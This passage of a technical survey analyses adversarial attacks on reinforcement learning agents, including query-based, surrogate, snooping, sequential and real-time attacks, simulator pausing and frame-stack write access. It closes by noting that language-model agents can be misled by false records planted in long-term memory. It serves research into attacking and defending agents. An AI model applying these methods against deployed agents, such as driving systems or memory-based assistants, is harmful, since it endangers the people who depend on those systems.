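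Other query-based searches need similar numbers. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks originally designed for image classifiers, SimBA and Square, on simulated robots that see through a camera. SimBA used 400 queries per step and Square used 202. SimBA reduced the reward of a running robot from 859 to 52. Square had almost no effect on one reaching task, where the robot scored 870.7 under attack and 870.9 without it.

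### Sending the queries before the attack

SEBA makes no queries during the attack. Its attacker trains a generator, a network that takes the current image and produces a perturbation in a single forward pass. The generator cannot learn from the victim's gradients, so a second network, the shadow critic, learns to predict how much reward the victim will collect when it receives perturbed images. The attacker back-propagates through this critic to adjust the generator so that the predicted reward falls. A third network learns to tell perturbed images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to see.

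With ε = 8/255, SEBA reduced the Pong score of an agent trained with Rainbow, an improved DQN, from 21 to 3. OPTIMAL, an earlier black-box attack that also trains its attacker in advance, reduced it only to 18. PA-AD reduced it to −21, but it uses the victim's weights.

Training SEBA on an Atari game takes 400,000 queries to the victim and 80,000 steps in the real environment, compared with 2 million of each for both rival methods. Much of the reduction in environment steps comes from a world model, a network that learns to predict the next image and reward so the attacker can train on simulated games. The world model does not reduce the number of queries. When Huang, Jin and colleagues removed it in the robot experiments, the environment steps rose from 160,000 to 800,000, but the number of queries stayed at 800,000.

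A deployed agent making 15 decisions per second would need more than seven hours to answer 400,000 queries. Most of the queries also involve images from the world model, which the agent would not encounter in normal play. In practice, SEBA therefore needs a copy of the victim that the attacker can query in private.

An attacker can prepare in the same way to alter actions instead of observations. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an attacker to steer a simulated robot towards the wrong destination. They assumed access to a working copy or surrogate of both the policy and its environment, and trained the attacker for 5 million steps. In the simpler of their two tasks, an attacker that saw only the robot's actions and distance from the wrong destination got the robot there about 11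 times per episode. An attacker that also saw the robot's observations succeeded only about six times, so the extra information seems to have made learning harder.

### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker with a surrogate model can back-propagate through it instead of the victim. If the surrogate is about as large as the DQN, one gradient step takes about as long as FGSM did on Pong, so the attack is fast enough to run in real time. Tekgul and Marchal say that methods that approximate the victim's policy cannot run in real time because they query the agent repeatedly. That objection is fair for finite differences, but an attacker can train a surrogate before the attack begins, sometimes without querying the victim.

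To train the usual surrogate, the attacker needs access to the victim's training environment, which is easy to get for an Atari game but much harder for a company's private simulator. Attacks built on a surrogate also transfer unreliably to the victim. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes failures to perturbations that fit the surrogate too closely and do not match how the victim makes decisions. FGSM lost much of its effect when transferred, especially on three simulated control tasks, while an attack based on the Carlini-Wagner method remained effective.

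Attacks may transfer better from surrogates that imitate the victim. Xiao and colleagues recorded the victim's Q-values for many states and trained a surrogate to reproduce the relative preferences they imply. On TORCS, attacks built with this surrogate did more damage than those built with the usual kind, even when its architecture differed from the victim's. But a deployed agent does not normally reveal its Q-values, which show how it ranks every action.

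### Imitating the victim from recordings

Recorded actions are easier to obtain than Q-values. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) recorded agents playing CartPole, a simple task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. They trained imitations on the recordings, then computed FGSM perturbations against the imitations and tried them on the original agents. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 500, on which a perturbation changed the original agent's action.

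| Recorded steps | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |

Even with 5,000 recorded steps, the perturbations worked about a third of the time. An agent making 15 decisions per second would produce that many steps in under six minutes. But CartPole has only four input numbers, and an agent that works from images probably takes much longer to imitate. The method also needs the victim's rewards and a replica of its environment, where the imitation continues training after it has been trained on the recordings.

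Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, considered continuous querying infeasible. Without using the environment, they trained a network on 500 recorded games to predict the victim's next action from its recent observations and actions. The predictions were 97 per cent accurate on Pong and 86 per cent on Space Invaders. Perturbations computed on this network were better than random noise at changing individual actions (measured on CartPole) but hardly any better at reducing the score.

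One reason may be that the imitation was trained only on normal play. Once an attack pushes the agent into unusual situations, the imitation no longer predicts its actions well, and Zhao and colleagues found that their attacks weakened as they went on. The imitation may still be useful to an attacker who cares about a particular moment. The same paper describes a "time-bomb" attack, which perturbs the current observation to change an action several steps later.

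Zhao and colleagues concluded that every such attack should have to beat random noise, and that earlier work had not checked this properly. Noise seems to harm some agents more than others. Zhao and colleagues' Pong agent failed under a perturbation of 0.8, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Spread evenly over an 84×84 frame, that is just under 0.01 per pixel, and Tekgul and Marchal's Pong agents withstood that much noise.

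In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) also found that small amounts of noise badly affected ordinary agents. They therefore trained all their victims to tolerate noise before attacking them, so their experiments better test whether the attacks do anything that noise does not.

### Snooping attacks

In these experiments, the attacker has no access to the environment and never chooses what the victim sees during preparation. The attacker can always read the frames, and in some versions can also eavesdrop on the actions, the rewards or both. Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera images by wireless to a server, where the agent runs, and receives its commands over a separate channel. Encryption might hide one channel but not the other. They designed a different surrogate for each case:

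- With frames alone, the attacker trains a "psychic", which predicts the next frame. How the paddle moves between frames gives some indication of what the agent chose to do.
- With frames and rewards, the attacker trains an "assessor", which predicts how much reward the victim will go on to collect.
- With frames and actions, the attacker trains an "imitator", which predicts the victim's action.

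The attacker then computes a one-step gradient perturbation on the surrogate and adds it to the victim's input. Inkawhich and colleagues tested this against DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. The imitator did about as much damage as a conventional surrogate used by an attacker with full access to the environment. The assessor usually needed larger perturbations for the same effect. The psychic was generally the weakest but roughly matched the others on Breakout, where the next frame is entirely predictable from the current one.

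Surprisingly, the psychic works even though it models neither actions nor winning. The proposed explanation is that any network that learns a related task relies on many of the same parts of the image. If so, keeping the actions and rewards secret gives only limited protection to an agent whose camera images an attacker can read and alter.

An attacker who can observe all three signals can also choose when to attack. For each possible action, one network predicts the next frame and the assessor estimates that frame's value. The attacker perturbs the current frame if these values differ widely. This worked better than attacking at random moments but worse than using a conventional surrogate, which had learned from its own mistakes which moments matter.

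The perturbations that took the least computation did best. An iterative version of the attack was no better than the one-step version, and Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that repeated refinement fits the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. That would help an attacker with little time, but the Carlini-Wagner method's good results in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* suggest that more computation does not always make transfer worse.

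Snooping replaces queries with recordings, which take time to collect. Inkawhich and colleagues gathered 100,000 observations at a time, which is almost two hours of play at 15 decisions per second. They trained on each set 30 times in batches of 64 and continued until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration means one batch, that comes to about 53 sets, or four days of continuous play. They do not report how well a shorter recording would work. Once the attack begins, the attacker must be able to change the frames as well as read them.

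## Pausing, resetting and replaying the environment

In most reinforcement learning experiments, the environment is a simulator that advances only when the agent's program passes it an action. It moves forward one step, returns a new observation, and then waits for the next action. An attacker can therefore spend an hour computing a perturbation between two steps of Pong, and the ball will not have moved. *ROOM* (2022) points out that slow iterative attacks assume "an infinite online time budget", which an ordinary simulator provides.

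### Simulators that wait

CARLA is a free simulator for research on self-driving cars. A server runs the simulated town, and client programs control vehicles in it and collect their camera images. In synchronous mode, the server waits for a message from the client, called a tick, before each step. In asynchronous mode, it runs as fast as it can without waiting. Asynchronous mode is the default, according to *Synchrony and time-step*, a documentation page for a release older than the current CARLA 1.0.

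The user also sets how much simulated time passes in each step. This can be fixed, at 0.05 seconds for example, or vary with the time the step takes to compute. The table shows what happens in each combination if an attacker adds one second of computation to a single frame.

| Mode | Time step | Effect of the extra second |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Fixed | None, because the world stands still |
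| Synchronous | Variable | One very long step, with unreliable physics |
| Asynchronous | Fixed | The world moves on by as many steps as the server can compute in a second |
| Asynchronous | Variable | The world moves on by about a second |

Only the last combination gives the attacker about as much time as a real road would. Asynchronous mode with a fixed step and a fast server can give the attacker less. But CARLA's developers recommend the first combination for precise work and for slow clients. Runs with a variable step are not repeatable, according to CARLA's *Configuring the simulation*, and in asynchronous mode a slow client can lose data or mix it up. Researchers who choose the best settings for a careful experiment therefore also remove the attacker's time limit.

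Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, object to the same arrangement from the agent's side. The standard theory assumes that the world stands still while the agent chooses, and they describe pausing a simulator to make this true as a trick. In their alternative, the agent has exactly one time step to choose, and the world carries on in the meantime:

$$s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad a_{t+1}\sim \pi(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

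Here $p$ gives the probability of each possible next state, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". While action $a_t$ moves the world from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the agent looks at $s_t$ and picks $a_{t+1}$, which takes effect one step later. The policy also needs $a_t$ as an input, because $s_{t+1}$ depends on both $s_t$ and $a_t$.

Ramstedt and Pal prove that an ordinary turn-based simulator can exactly reproduce real-time interaction in which the agent takes one step to choose each action, if the simulator stores each new action and applies it one step late. The same method would work for testing attacks. If an attack takes three steps to compute, the simulator can apply each perturbation three steps late, so the test doesn't have to run in real time.

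Their ideal agent finishes choosing an action just as the next observation arrives. This would leave an attacker with a time budget of zero, so any perturbation computed from the latest frame would come too late. The DQN on Pong is far from this ideal because it is idle for about 98 per cent of each frame.

### Which powers exist outside a simulator

Control over the environment can mean several things, and some are much harder to get than others.

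The mildest form of environment control is delaying a step. An attacker who intercepts a car's camera feed can hold back a frame, but the traffic keeps moving, so the delay only makes the victim's information older. Few systems pause until their agent acts. Turn-based games do, as do robots that stand still between batches of actions.

Emulators routinely save a snapshot of a game and reload it later, but nobody can return a real road to an earlier state. The nearest physical equivalent is a repetitive task, such as a robot lifting the same part from the same tray all day. An attacker could try a different perturbation on each lift, but would get only one attempt per lift, and each attempt might draw attention.

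An attacker who can restore the environment to an earlier state can also try several perturbations from that state and keep the one with the worst outcome for the victim. Outside a simulator, the attacker needs a model to predict the outcome of each perturbation, and the quality of the choice depends on how accurate those predictions are.

Training in a replica beforehand is much more realistic because it requires no access to the running system. The attacker can pause and rewind a private simulator at will. The driving simulator CARLA can run complete driving systems, including Autoware and Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super, so an attacker targeting one of them could practise in a downloaded simulated town. A company's private software is harder to copy.

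An attacker with a copy of the agent's network can find a perturbation that changes the agent's next action by testing many versions of a single frame on that copy, without running the game. The difficulty is time, because the real game continues during the search. Tekgul and Marchal's objection that the iterative attacks by Lin and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues have to reset the environment is therefore mostly wrong. An attacker needs resets only to see how events unfold after each attempt, as in Xiao and colleagues' search for road conditions that make a car crash.

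### The sequential attack

Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack that uses the similarity between consecutive frames to avoid computing a new perturbation for each one. Tekgul and Marchal call this attack OSFW, short for its original label, "obs-seq-fgsm-wb". It has three steps:

- Record the first $k$ states of the game without changing them, and compute the gradient of the FGSM loss at each.
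- Average the $k$ gradients, keep the signs and multiply by ε.
- Add the result to every later state until the game ends.

As a formula, the perturbation is

$$r=\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_{s_i}J(s_i)\right)$$

where $J(s_i)$ is the loss at the $i$-th state. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign contributes little to the average, so the perturbation follows directions that many of the opening states share.

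Xiao and colleagues tested this on the driving simulator TORCS with ε at 0.05 and 0.1, and they present the rewards only as curves. They report that the perturbation may be inaccurate when estimated from $k=10$ frames, and that the attack works reasonably well with $k=60$. Random noise added to the same frames was not effective. On Pong, 10 frames were enough for a strong attack, while on Enduro, an Atari racing game, 160 worked better than 10 or 60. An agent making 15 decisions per second takes almost 11 seconds to produce 160 states, and it plays undisturbed until then.

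In some versions, the attacker averages over only a fifth of the opening frames, choosing those where the agent's Q-values differ most between actions. This worked better than choosing the frames where they differ least. Xiao and colleagues offer a proof that frames with high Q-value variance are better to attack, but it applies to perturbing those frames themselves. This attack uses them only to compute a perturbation for later frames, so the evidence for selecting them comes from the experiments.

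### Is it fast enough?

Xiao and colleagues mark the attack as real-time. Tekgul and Marchal found that it took 5.3 seconds to compute the perturbation for a DQN on Pong, 7.02 seconds for a PPO agent and 7.2 for an A2C agent. They conclude that the attacker must either freeze the game or let 102 states go by on average. They get this number from

$$\text{states missed}=\frac{\text{online cost}}{T_{max}\times N}$$

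where $N=4$, because the agent builds a new state only on every fourth frame. For the DQN this gives $5.3/(0.0163\times 4)\approx 81$. The other two agents, with a budget of 15.7 milliseconds, come to 112 and 115, and the average of the three is between 102 and 103. The formula slightly overstates the loss, because the game advances once per frame interval of 16.7 milliseconds and not once per $T_{max}$. With the full interval, the average is about 98 states, or six and a half seconds of play.

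The two papers disagree largely because they define "real-time" differently. Xiao and colleagues count an attack as real-time if it can produce each perturbation quickly after some initial computing. OSFW clearly meets that standard, since after the opening it only adds a finished perturbation to each state. Xiao and colleagues even apply the label to versions that estimate each opening gradient through thousands of queries. Tekgul and Marchal count all computing done while the victim is running, including work the attacker does only once. Their definition is more useful for a live system, but an attack that misses the deadline once and then works for the rest of the game is much less limited than one that misses it at every frame.

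The measured times on Pong are also surprisingly long, and something other than the gradients probably accounts for most of them. FGSM needs 1.3 milliseconds for one gradient on the same DQN, so 160 gradients would take about 0.2 seconds, and 5.3 seconds would be enough for about 4,000. On the two simulated walking robots, OSFW took 0.02 seconds, roughly 60 times as long as FGSM, which is about how long averaging 60 gradients should take.

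An attacker could also avoid nearly all of the wait by computing each gradient as its state arrives and keeping a running total. Computing one gradient fits easily into the time budget, so the perturbation would be ready almost as soon as the last of the $k$ states arrives. The attacker would need a separate copy of the victim's network, since back-propagating through the victim itself could interrupt it. Tekgul and Marchal's variant, OSFW(U), uses such a copy to compute the perturbation before the game begins.

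A more lasting weakness is that OSFW depends on how each game starts. Tekgul and Marchal found that its effect varied greatly against an A2C agent on Breakout, where the agent behaved differently from game to game, and against a PPO agent on Freeway, where the opening states apparently did not contain enough information about the rest of the game.

### The enchanting attack

The attacks above are meant to make the agent fail in any way possible. Lin and colleagues designed their second attack, the enchanting attack, to lead the agent into a particular situation, such as a self-driving car hitting a chosen obstacle.

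At each step, the attacker uses a network that predicts future video frames to search for a sequence of actions leading to the target. The attacker then uses a Carlini-Wagner perturbation to make the agent take the first action in the sequence, observes the real result, and plans again from there.

Because the attacker replans, it can continue the attack after a failed perturbation without rewinding the environment to try again. It uses predicted futures instead of a simulator that can branch and rewind.

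The search requires a lot of computation because it tests 2,000 sequences in each of five rounds, or 10,000 predicted futures per step, and some of these futures are dozens of steps long. With 67 milliseconds between decisions, an attacker who computes the futures one at a time has less than 7 microseconds for each. Parallel hardware would help, but the five rounds have to run in order, and the attacker also needs time for the Carlini-Wagner optimisation.

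The attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of five Atari games when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where several enemies appear at random and the prediction network was less accurate. Driving among other vehicles and pedestrians is more like those two games than like Pong.

The way Lin and colleagues chose the targets also made the task easier. They saved a snapshot of the game, took a series of random actions and recorded the resulting screen. They then restored the snapshot and launched the attack with that screen as the target. This guaranteed that the agent could reach the target from its starting point in the number of steps allowed. An attacker on a road would have to find a reachable target without a snapshot, and would need an image of it for the planner to compare with its predictions. Lin and colleagues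 counted an attack as successful if the final screen was close enough to the target image, but they do not report how often an undisturbed agent would have ended up equally close.

To use the attack outside a simulator, an attacker would therefore need a target known to be within reach, accurate predictions of everything else that moves, and a planner that finishes within one control step. The planner's speed depends mainly on hardware, but better hardware does not make other people's behaviour predictable.

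### Streams that pass only once

An attacker who intercepts frames can look at each one before altering it. An attacker who plays a sound or shines a light usually cannot, because the victim receives each moment of the signal at the same time as the attacker. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, studied this case. Their attacker has to choose each perturbation from earlier data alone:

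$$r_t=g(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-d-1})$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the successive points of the signal, $r_t$ is the perturbation at time $t$, $g$ is the attacker's network, and $d$ is the delay from computing and emitting the perturbation. Waiting lets the attacker observe more of the signal but leaves less of it to alter.

Gong and colleagues attacked a system that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "go", in one-second recordings. The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and used a neural network to decide when to emit them. To train the network, the researchers first ran a slow attack that searched each full recording for the best five moments. The network then learned to predict those moments from the part of the recording it had received so far. This preparation took about 750 calls to the speech system for each of more than 20,000 recordings,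 or some 15 million in all.

With bursts at full volume, the slow attack changed the recognised word in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the real-time attack did so in up to 43.5 per cent. In one example, the network's estimate settled only after half of the speech had passed, and by then the network had already emitted three of the five bursts.

Acting without hindsight seems to explain only a small part of the gap, though. On average, the bursts came 0.1135 seconds away from the moments the slow attack had chosen, and the network would still have been off by 0.1091 seconds after hearing the whole recording. Most of the error came from the network imitating the slow attack imperfectly, partly because the slow attack involves chance and can choose different moments for the same recording. A better-trained network might therefore close much of the gap. The test also left out the loss and distortion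 of sound as it travels through the air, which would make a real attack harder.

An attack on an agent's camera images has the same problem as an attack on speech if it misses its deadline. If a perturbation takes three frames to compute, it arrives in a frame that the attacker had not seen when computing it. The attacker would also have to predict the effects of earlier perturbations, because a game takes a different course once the agent makes a mistake, whereas a speaker finishes the word regardless of the noise.

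An attacker who sees each input only once also has more trouble deciding when to attack. Lin and colleagues tested their strategically-timed attack with several thresholds over whole games, but an attacker of a live system may get no practice games. In *Online Adversarial Attacks*, Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who sits between a car's sensors and its controls and can alter only $k$ of the next $n$ inputs without too much risk of detection. The attacker must decide whether to alter each input before seeing the next and cannot change the decision later.

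This is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one by one and must accept or reject each on the spot. Mladenovic and colleagues' method, VIRTUAL+, only observes the first part of the stream and lists the $k$ inputs that would have been easiest to attack. It then attacks each new input that is at least as easy to attack as the hardest one on the list, replaces that hardest one with the new input, and stops after $k$ attacks. They prove that, in a long stream, the method achieves on average at least 42.7 per cent of the total value possible with perfect hindsight for two attacks, and at least 47.7 per cent for four.

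It did much better than that when Mladenovic and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, using perturbations computed on a surrogate model. The table shows how many of 1,000 attacks succeeded on two sets of photographs.

| Images | Attack | Random choice | VIRTUAL+ | Choice with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 59.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 68.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
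| ImageNet | FGSM | 65.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 73.8% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

PGD beats FGSM when the attacker picks images at random but loses to it when the attacker picks them well. This helps an attacker with little time, since FGSM needs only one gradient step. According to Mladenovic and colleagues, PGD fails on many images that look promising on the surrogate, which makes its targets harder to choose. On a third dataset, the handwritten digits of MNIST, the PGD results are hard to interpret because random choice (67.9 per cent) beat even choice with hindsight (49.6 per cent).

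Like the strategically-timed attack, the method does not extend the deadline for any frame, and it has to compute a perturbation even for inputs it does not attack. It also assumes that inputs arrive in random order and that attacking one does not affect the next, but neither assumption holds for an agent. In Pong, the critical moments come each time the ball approaches the paddle, and one successful attack changes every frame that follows. VIRTUAL+ might still work reasonably well in a game, but its guarantees would not apply.

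Mladenovic and colleagues say that earlier attacks on streams, including Gong and colleagues', need several passes through the data. Gong and colleagues' attack needs several passes only to train its network, which then processes each recording once.

### Slowing the victim down

A real-time environment keeps running while either the attacker or the victim computes, so an attacker could look for inputs that make the victim slow instead of wrong. This would not work against the DQN, which performs the same calculations whatever is on the screen. It could work against a system whose workload depends on its input, such as an object detector that sorts through every candidate it finds, or a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The attack would appear harmless in a turn-based simulator, because the simulator would pause until the victim had finished.

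Ramstedt and Pal measured how a delay affects performance when there is no attacker. They trained Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm for controlling simulated robots, on turn-based and real-time versions of the same tasks. It did worse in the real-time versions, where each action takes effect one step late. Those agents were trained with the delay throughout, so an agent that first encountered it during an attack would probably do even worse. A slow agent may also lose information. In CARLA's asynchronous mode, for example, a client that falls behind can miss data or get data from different moments mixed together.

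Training an agent for a delay helps. Ramstedt and Pal's algorithm for real-time interaction outperformed Soft Actor-Critic in both real-time and non-real-time settings. But their delay was always exactly one step, and an attacker could lengthen it or vary it.

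## Changing observations the agent has already stored

An attacker who cannot change stored frames has to perturb each frame as it arrives. This rules out the usual form of FGSM, which changes all four frames in the stack, but other attacks can still work because each perturbed frame stays in the victim's memory for the next three decisions.

### The stack, frame by frame

The blog post *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games* (2016) explains that the standard DQN uses overlapping stacks of frames. Each decision adds one frame and drops the oldest, so if we number the frames that the agent keeps, the first state contains frames 1 to 4 and the second contains frames 2 to 5.

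The table shows what happens if an attacker starts at frame 5 and can change only new frames. A prime marks a perturbed frame.

| Time since the attack began | Frames in the stack | Share of the input perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
| 0 ms | 2, 3, 4, 5′ | One quarter |
| 67 ms | 3, 4, 5′, 6′ | Half |
| 133 ms | 4, 5′, 6′, 7′ | Three quarters |
| 200 ms | 5′, 6′, 7′, 8′ | All |

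When frame 5 arrives, FGSM on the whole state computes a perturbation for frames 2 to 5. The victim had already stored frames 2, 3 and 4 by then, so the attacker can change them only with write access to the victim's memory.

The attacker still needs write access after frame 8, because FGSM computes a new perturbation for the whole state at every decision. It would perturb frame 5 when that frame is the newest, then replace that perturbation with a different one at each of the next three decisions. Without write access, frame 5 keeps its first perturbation. By frame 8 the attacker has perturbed all 28,224 input values, but can fit only the newest 7,056 to the current state.

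Rewriting the older frames can also push the perturbation past its bound. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin point out in their workshop paper *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* that some implementations would attack each stored frame several times. If the software adds each new perturbation to the last, a pixel can move by as much as 4ε before its frame leaves the stack.

According to Singh's student slides, *Experimenting with Input to the DQN*, the standard Atari software starts each game by filling the stack with four copies of the first frame. An attacker who perturbs that frame before the software copies it therefore perturbs all four copies, and does not have to wait for the stack to fill with perturbed frames.

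### Is write access too much to assume?

In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot and colleagues place the attacker between the agent and its environment, where they consider the system most vulnerable. The attacker may read the network's weights, but they consider it unrealistic to assume that the attacker can change the agent's inner workings. They add in their workshop paper that the agent may produce its state through complex internal processing, which an outsider cannot easily reach.

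With the usual research software, researchers can easily assume write access to stored observations without noticing. In the set-up that Singh describes, a wrapper around the game keeps the stack and passes all four frames to the agent together. A researcher who perturbs the wrapper's output therefore changes three old frames as well as the new one, without explicitly accessing any memory. This may be one reason early attacks treated the whole state as a single observation.

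By contrast, an attacker who only has to read the stored frames needs no access to the victim's memory, just a stolen copy of the weights. An attacker who intercepts every frame can keep a private copy of the stack, and one who arrives in the middle of a game can build a copy by watching three frames, which takes a fifth of a second.

Tekgul and Marchal also argue that an attacker who could rewrite the victim's memory would not need to compute subtle perturbations, because they could overwrite the memory to ruin the agent's performance. This is true if nobody monitors the agent's input. But the same paper excludes crude changes to new frames, such as swapping one video frame for another, because they are easy to detect. Crude changes to stored frames could be just as easy to detect if the system logs or displays the agent's input, so an attacker with write access might still benefit from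 subtle ones.

The argument is even weaker when the attacker has only partial access, a case neither paper covers. Suppose malicious code has taken over the program that manages a robot's image buffer. It could rewrite all four stored frames, but not the network's weights or the motor commands. With a stolen copy of the weights, the attacker could use FGSM on the whole state, and would have a reason to keep the changes small if another program also checked the images. If the malicious code controlled only the camera driver, it could change new images but not stored ones, so the attacker would be no better off than someone intercepting images on their way to the robot.

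Write access would also give the attacker more time. A frame stays in the stack for four decisions, so an attacker who is too slow to perturb it on arrival could still change it before the next decision, 67 milliseconds later. By then it is one of the three older frames, and the newest frame may reach the network unchanged.

How much an attacker gains from compromising one program therefore depends on how the developers divided up the system. Hussenot and colleagues' assumption is a sensible default for an attacker outside the agent, but it would understate what an attacker could do with code already running on the same computer.

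### Perturbing only the newest frame

FGSM needs only a small change to work without write access. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the newest frame and treats the older ones as fixed:

$$\eta_t=\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{o_t}J(\theta,\,f(o_t,o_{1:t-1}),\,y)\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the newest frame, $o_{1:t-1}$ are the earlier frames as the victim received them, including any perturbations, and $f$ is the function that builds the state. The rest of the formula is unchanged.

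An attacker who can change only the newest of the four frames controls a quarter as many pixels. If the network were a weighted sum and all four frames mattered equally, a perturbation with ε = 0.01 would shift its output by about 71 times the average weight, instead of 282. Perturbations remaining in the older frames could add to this shift or cancel part of it.

In their workshop paper, Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN and Rainbow agents playing Space Invaders by perturbing only the newest frame, which is a quarter of the agent's input. They cut the score by more than half with ε at or below 0.1, and to that of an agent acting at random with ε at or below 0.2. These values are on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, so they correspond to about 0.0004 and 0.0008 on a scale of 0 to 1.

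Rounding to whole brightness levels would erase perturbations this small, which weakens the paper's argument that attacking raw observations is more realistic. Some of the attacks limit only the overall size of the perturbation, so they can change fewer pixels by larger amounts, and those changes might partly survive rounding.

Steering an agent is harder than disrupting it. In the *CopyCAT* experiments, the attacker tried to make a DQN play like a Rainbow agent that scored higher on the same game. An action counted as a success if it matched what the Rainbow agent would have chosen. Hussenot and colleagues tested five trained DQNs, with 80 runs each, on Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid.

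On Space Invaders, FGSM on the newest frame succeeded for at most about 75 per cent of actions. With this attack, the DQN's score never reached the Rainbow agent's on any of the three games. CopyCAT, which adds one of a small set of masks prepared in advance, succeeded for more than 99 per cent of actions and raised the DQN's score to the Rainbow agent's. A much lower success rate may not be enough, since at one setting CopyCAT controlled 85 per cent of actions and the DQN still scored below the Rainbow agent.

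CopyCAT also changes only the newest frame, so these results do not show that the newest frame gives an attacker too little control. A more likely explanation is that FGSM takes a single gradient step, while Hussenot and colleagues optimised CopyCAT's masks over many steps. Their workshop paper supports this. In it, one-step attacks were too imprecise to make a DQN follow a Rainbow agent, but other gradient attacks on the newest frame raised the DQN's score almost to the Rainbow agent's average with ε at about 1.5 brightness levels. About 12 gradient steps fit into the DQN's time budget on Pong, so a short iterative attack might be able to steer an agent in real time without write access.

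FGSM did at least as well as CopyCAT when the victim was an untrained DQN with random weights. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that training makes a network harder to fool. They did not test FGSM on the whole state against the same agents in either of their papers, so the loss in effectiveness from leaving the stored frames unchanged remains unmeasured.

### Masks that depend on a frame's position

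Stored frames can also be a problem for attacks that prepare their perturbations in advance. Tekgul and Marchal propose two such attacks, UAP-S and UAP-O, which add the same universal perturbation to every state. UAP-S uses a different mask for each of the four positions in the stack, while UAP-O uses one mask for all four.

When stacks overlap, the newest frame gets the mask for position 4. At the next decision it moves to position 3, which has its own mask in UAP-S, but the frame still has the mask for position 4. After four frames, every frame in the stack has that mask, which is right only for the newest. The attacker could instead apply masks 1, 2, 3 and 4 to successive frames in turn, but all four would then be in the right position at only one decision in four and in the wrong position at the other three. UAP-O avoids the problem because its mask is the same in every position.

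It is unclear whether this affects the published results. Tekgul and Marchal define a state as the last four observations, and say that the agent builds a new one at every fourth observation. Taken literally, this means that the stacks do not overlap, so the first state contains frames 1 to 4 and the second contains frames 5 to 8. Each frame then has only one position, which the attacker can work out by counting, so UAP-S needs no write access. FGSM on the whole state still needs it, because the first three frames arrive before the attacker has seen the fourth. But Tekgul and Marchal based their agents on OpenAI Baselines, a code library whose Atari agents normally use overlapping stacks. If theirs did too, UAP-S would need the write access that the paper rules out to give every position its proper mask. The same applies to OSFW and OSFW(U), whose perturbations also differ by position.

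UAP-O is almost as effective as UAP-S. With ε = 0.01, UAP-S reduced a DQN's Pong score from 21 to −21, and UAP-O reduced it to −19.8. On Freeway, UAP-S reduced the score from 34 to 2.1, and UAP-O reduced it to 4.0.

Some agents have no stored frames for an attacker to change. For the two simulated walking robots, Tekgul and Marchal report UAP-S and UAP-O as a single attack, which suggests that each state is a single observation. If so, FGSM could perturb the whole state as it arrives, but they say that FGSM needs write access to the agent's memory in those tasks.

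### Recurrent policies

Instead of storing frames, a recurrent policy such as DreamerV3's updates a running summary, its hidden state, with each observation:

$$h_t=g(h_{t-1},o_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, $g$ is the part of the network that updates it, and $a_t$ is the action. Without write access, an attacker can influence $h_t$ only through the observations. FGSM on the newest frame works as before, with $h_{t-1}$ held fixed.

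A perturbation's effect no longer ends after four decisions, though. For small changes, its effect on the hidden state $k$ steps later depends on a product of derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial h_{t+k}}{\partial o_t}=\frac{\partial h_{t+k}}{\partial h_{t+k-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial o_t}$$

Each factor except the last measures how strongly one hidden state depends on the one before. A perturbation's effect fades within a few steps if these factors are small, but can continue after the attack has stopped if they are large. Clean frames from before the attack can also have lasting effects, so the attacker cannot count on controlling the whole input after any fixed number of frames. Planning a delayed effect is also difficult because the factors depend on observations that have not arrived yet.

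Read access to memory is more useful against these agents than against a DQN. The hidden state can depend on every observation since the episode began, so an attacker who starts observing late cannot reconstruct it exactly from a few frames. Even an attacker who has seen every frame may not have an exact copy of DreamerV3's latent state, because part of it is randomly sampled.

Wang and colleagues' attack harms DreamerV3 by changing only the current image, but it uses an ε more than nine times the value that makes a DQN lose every point on Pong. DreamerV3's recurrent state may partly explain this difference, but the two agents differ in many other ways.

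### Language-model agents with lasting memory

Some agents built on large language models have a long-term memory, where they save records of past requests and how they handled them. When a new request arrives, they retrieve the few most similar records and give them to the model as examples. A false record can therefore mislead the agent long after the attack.

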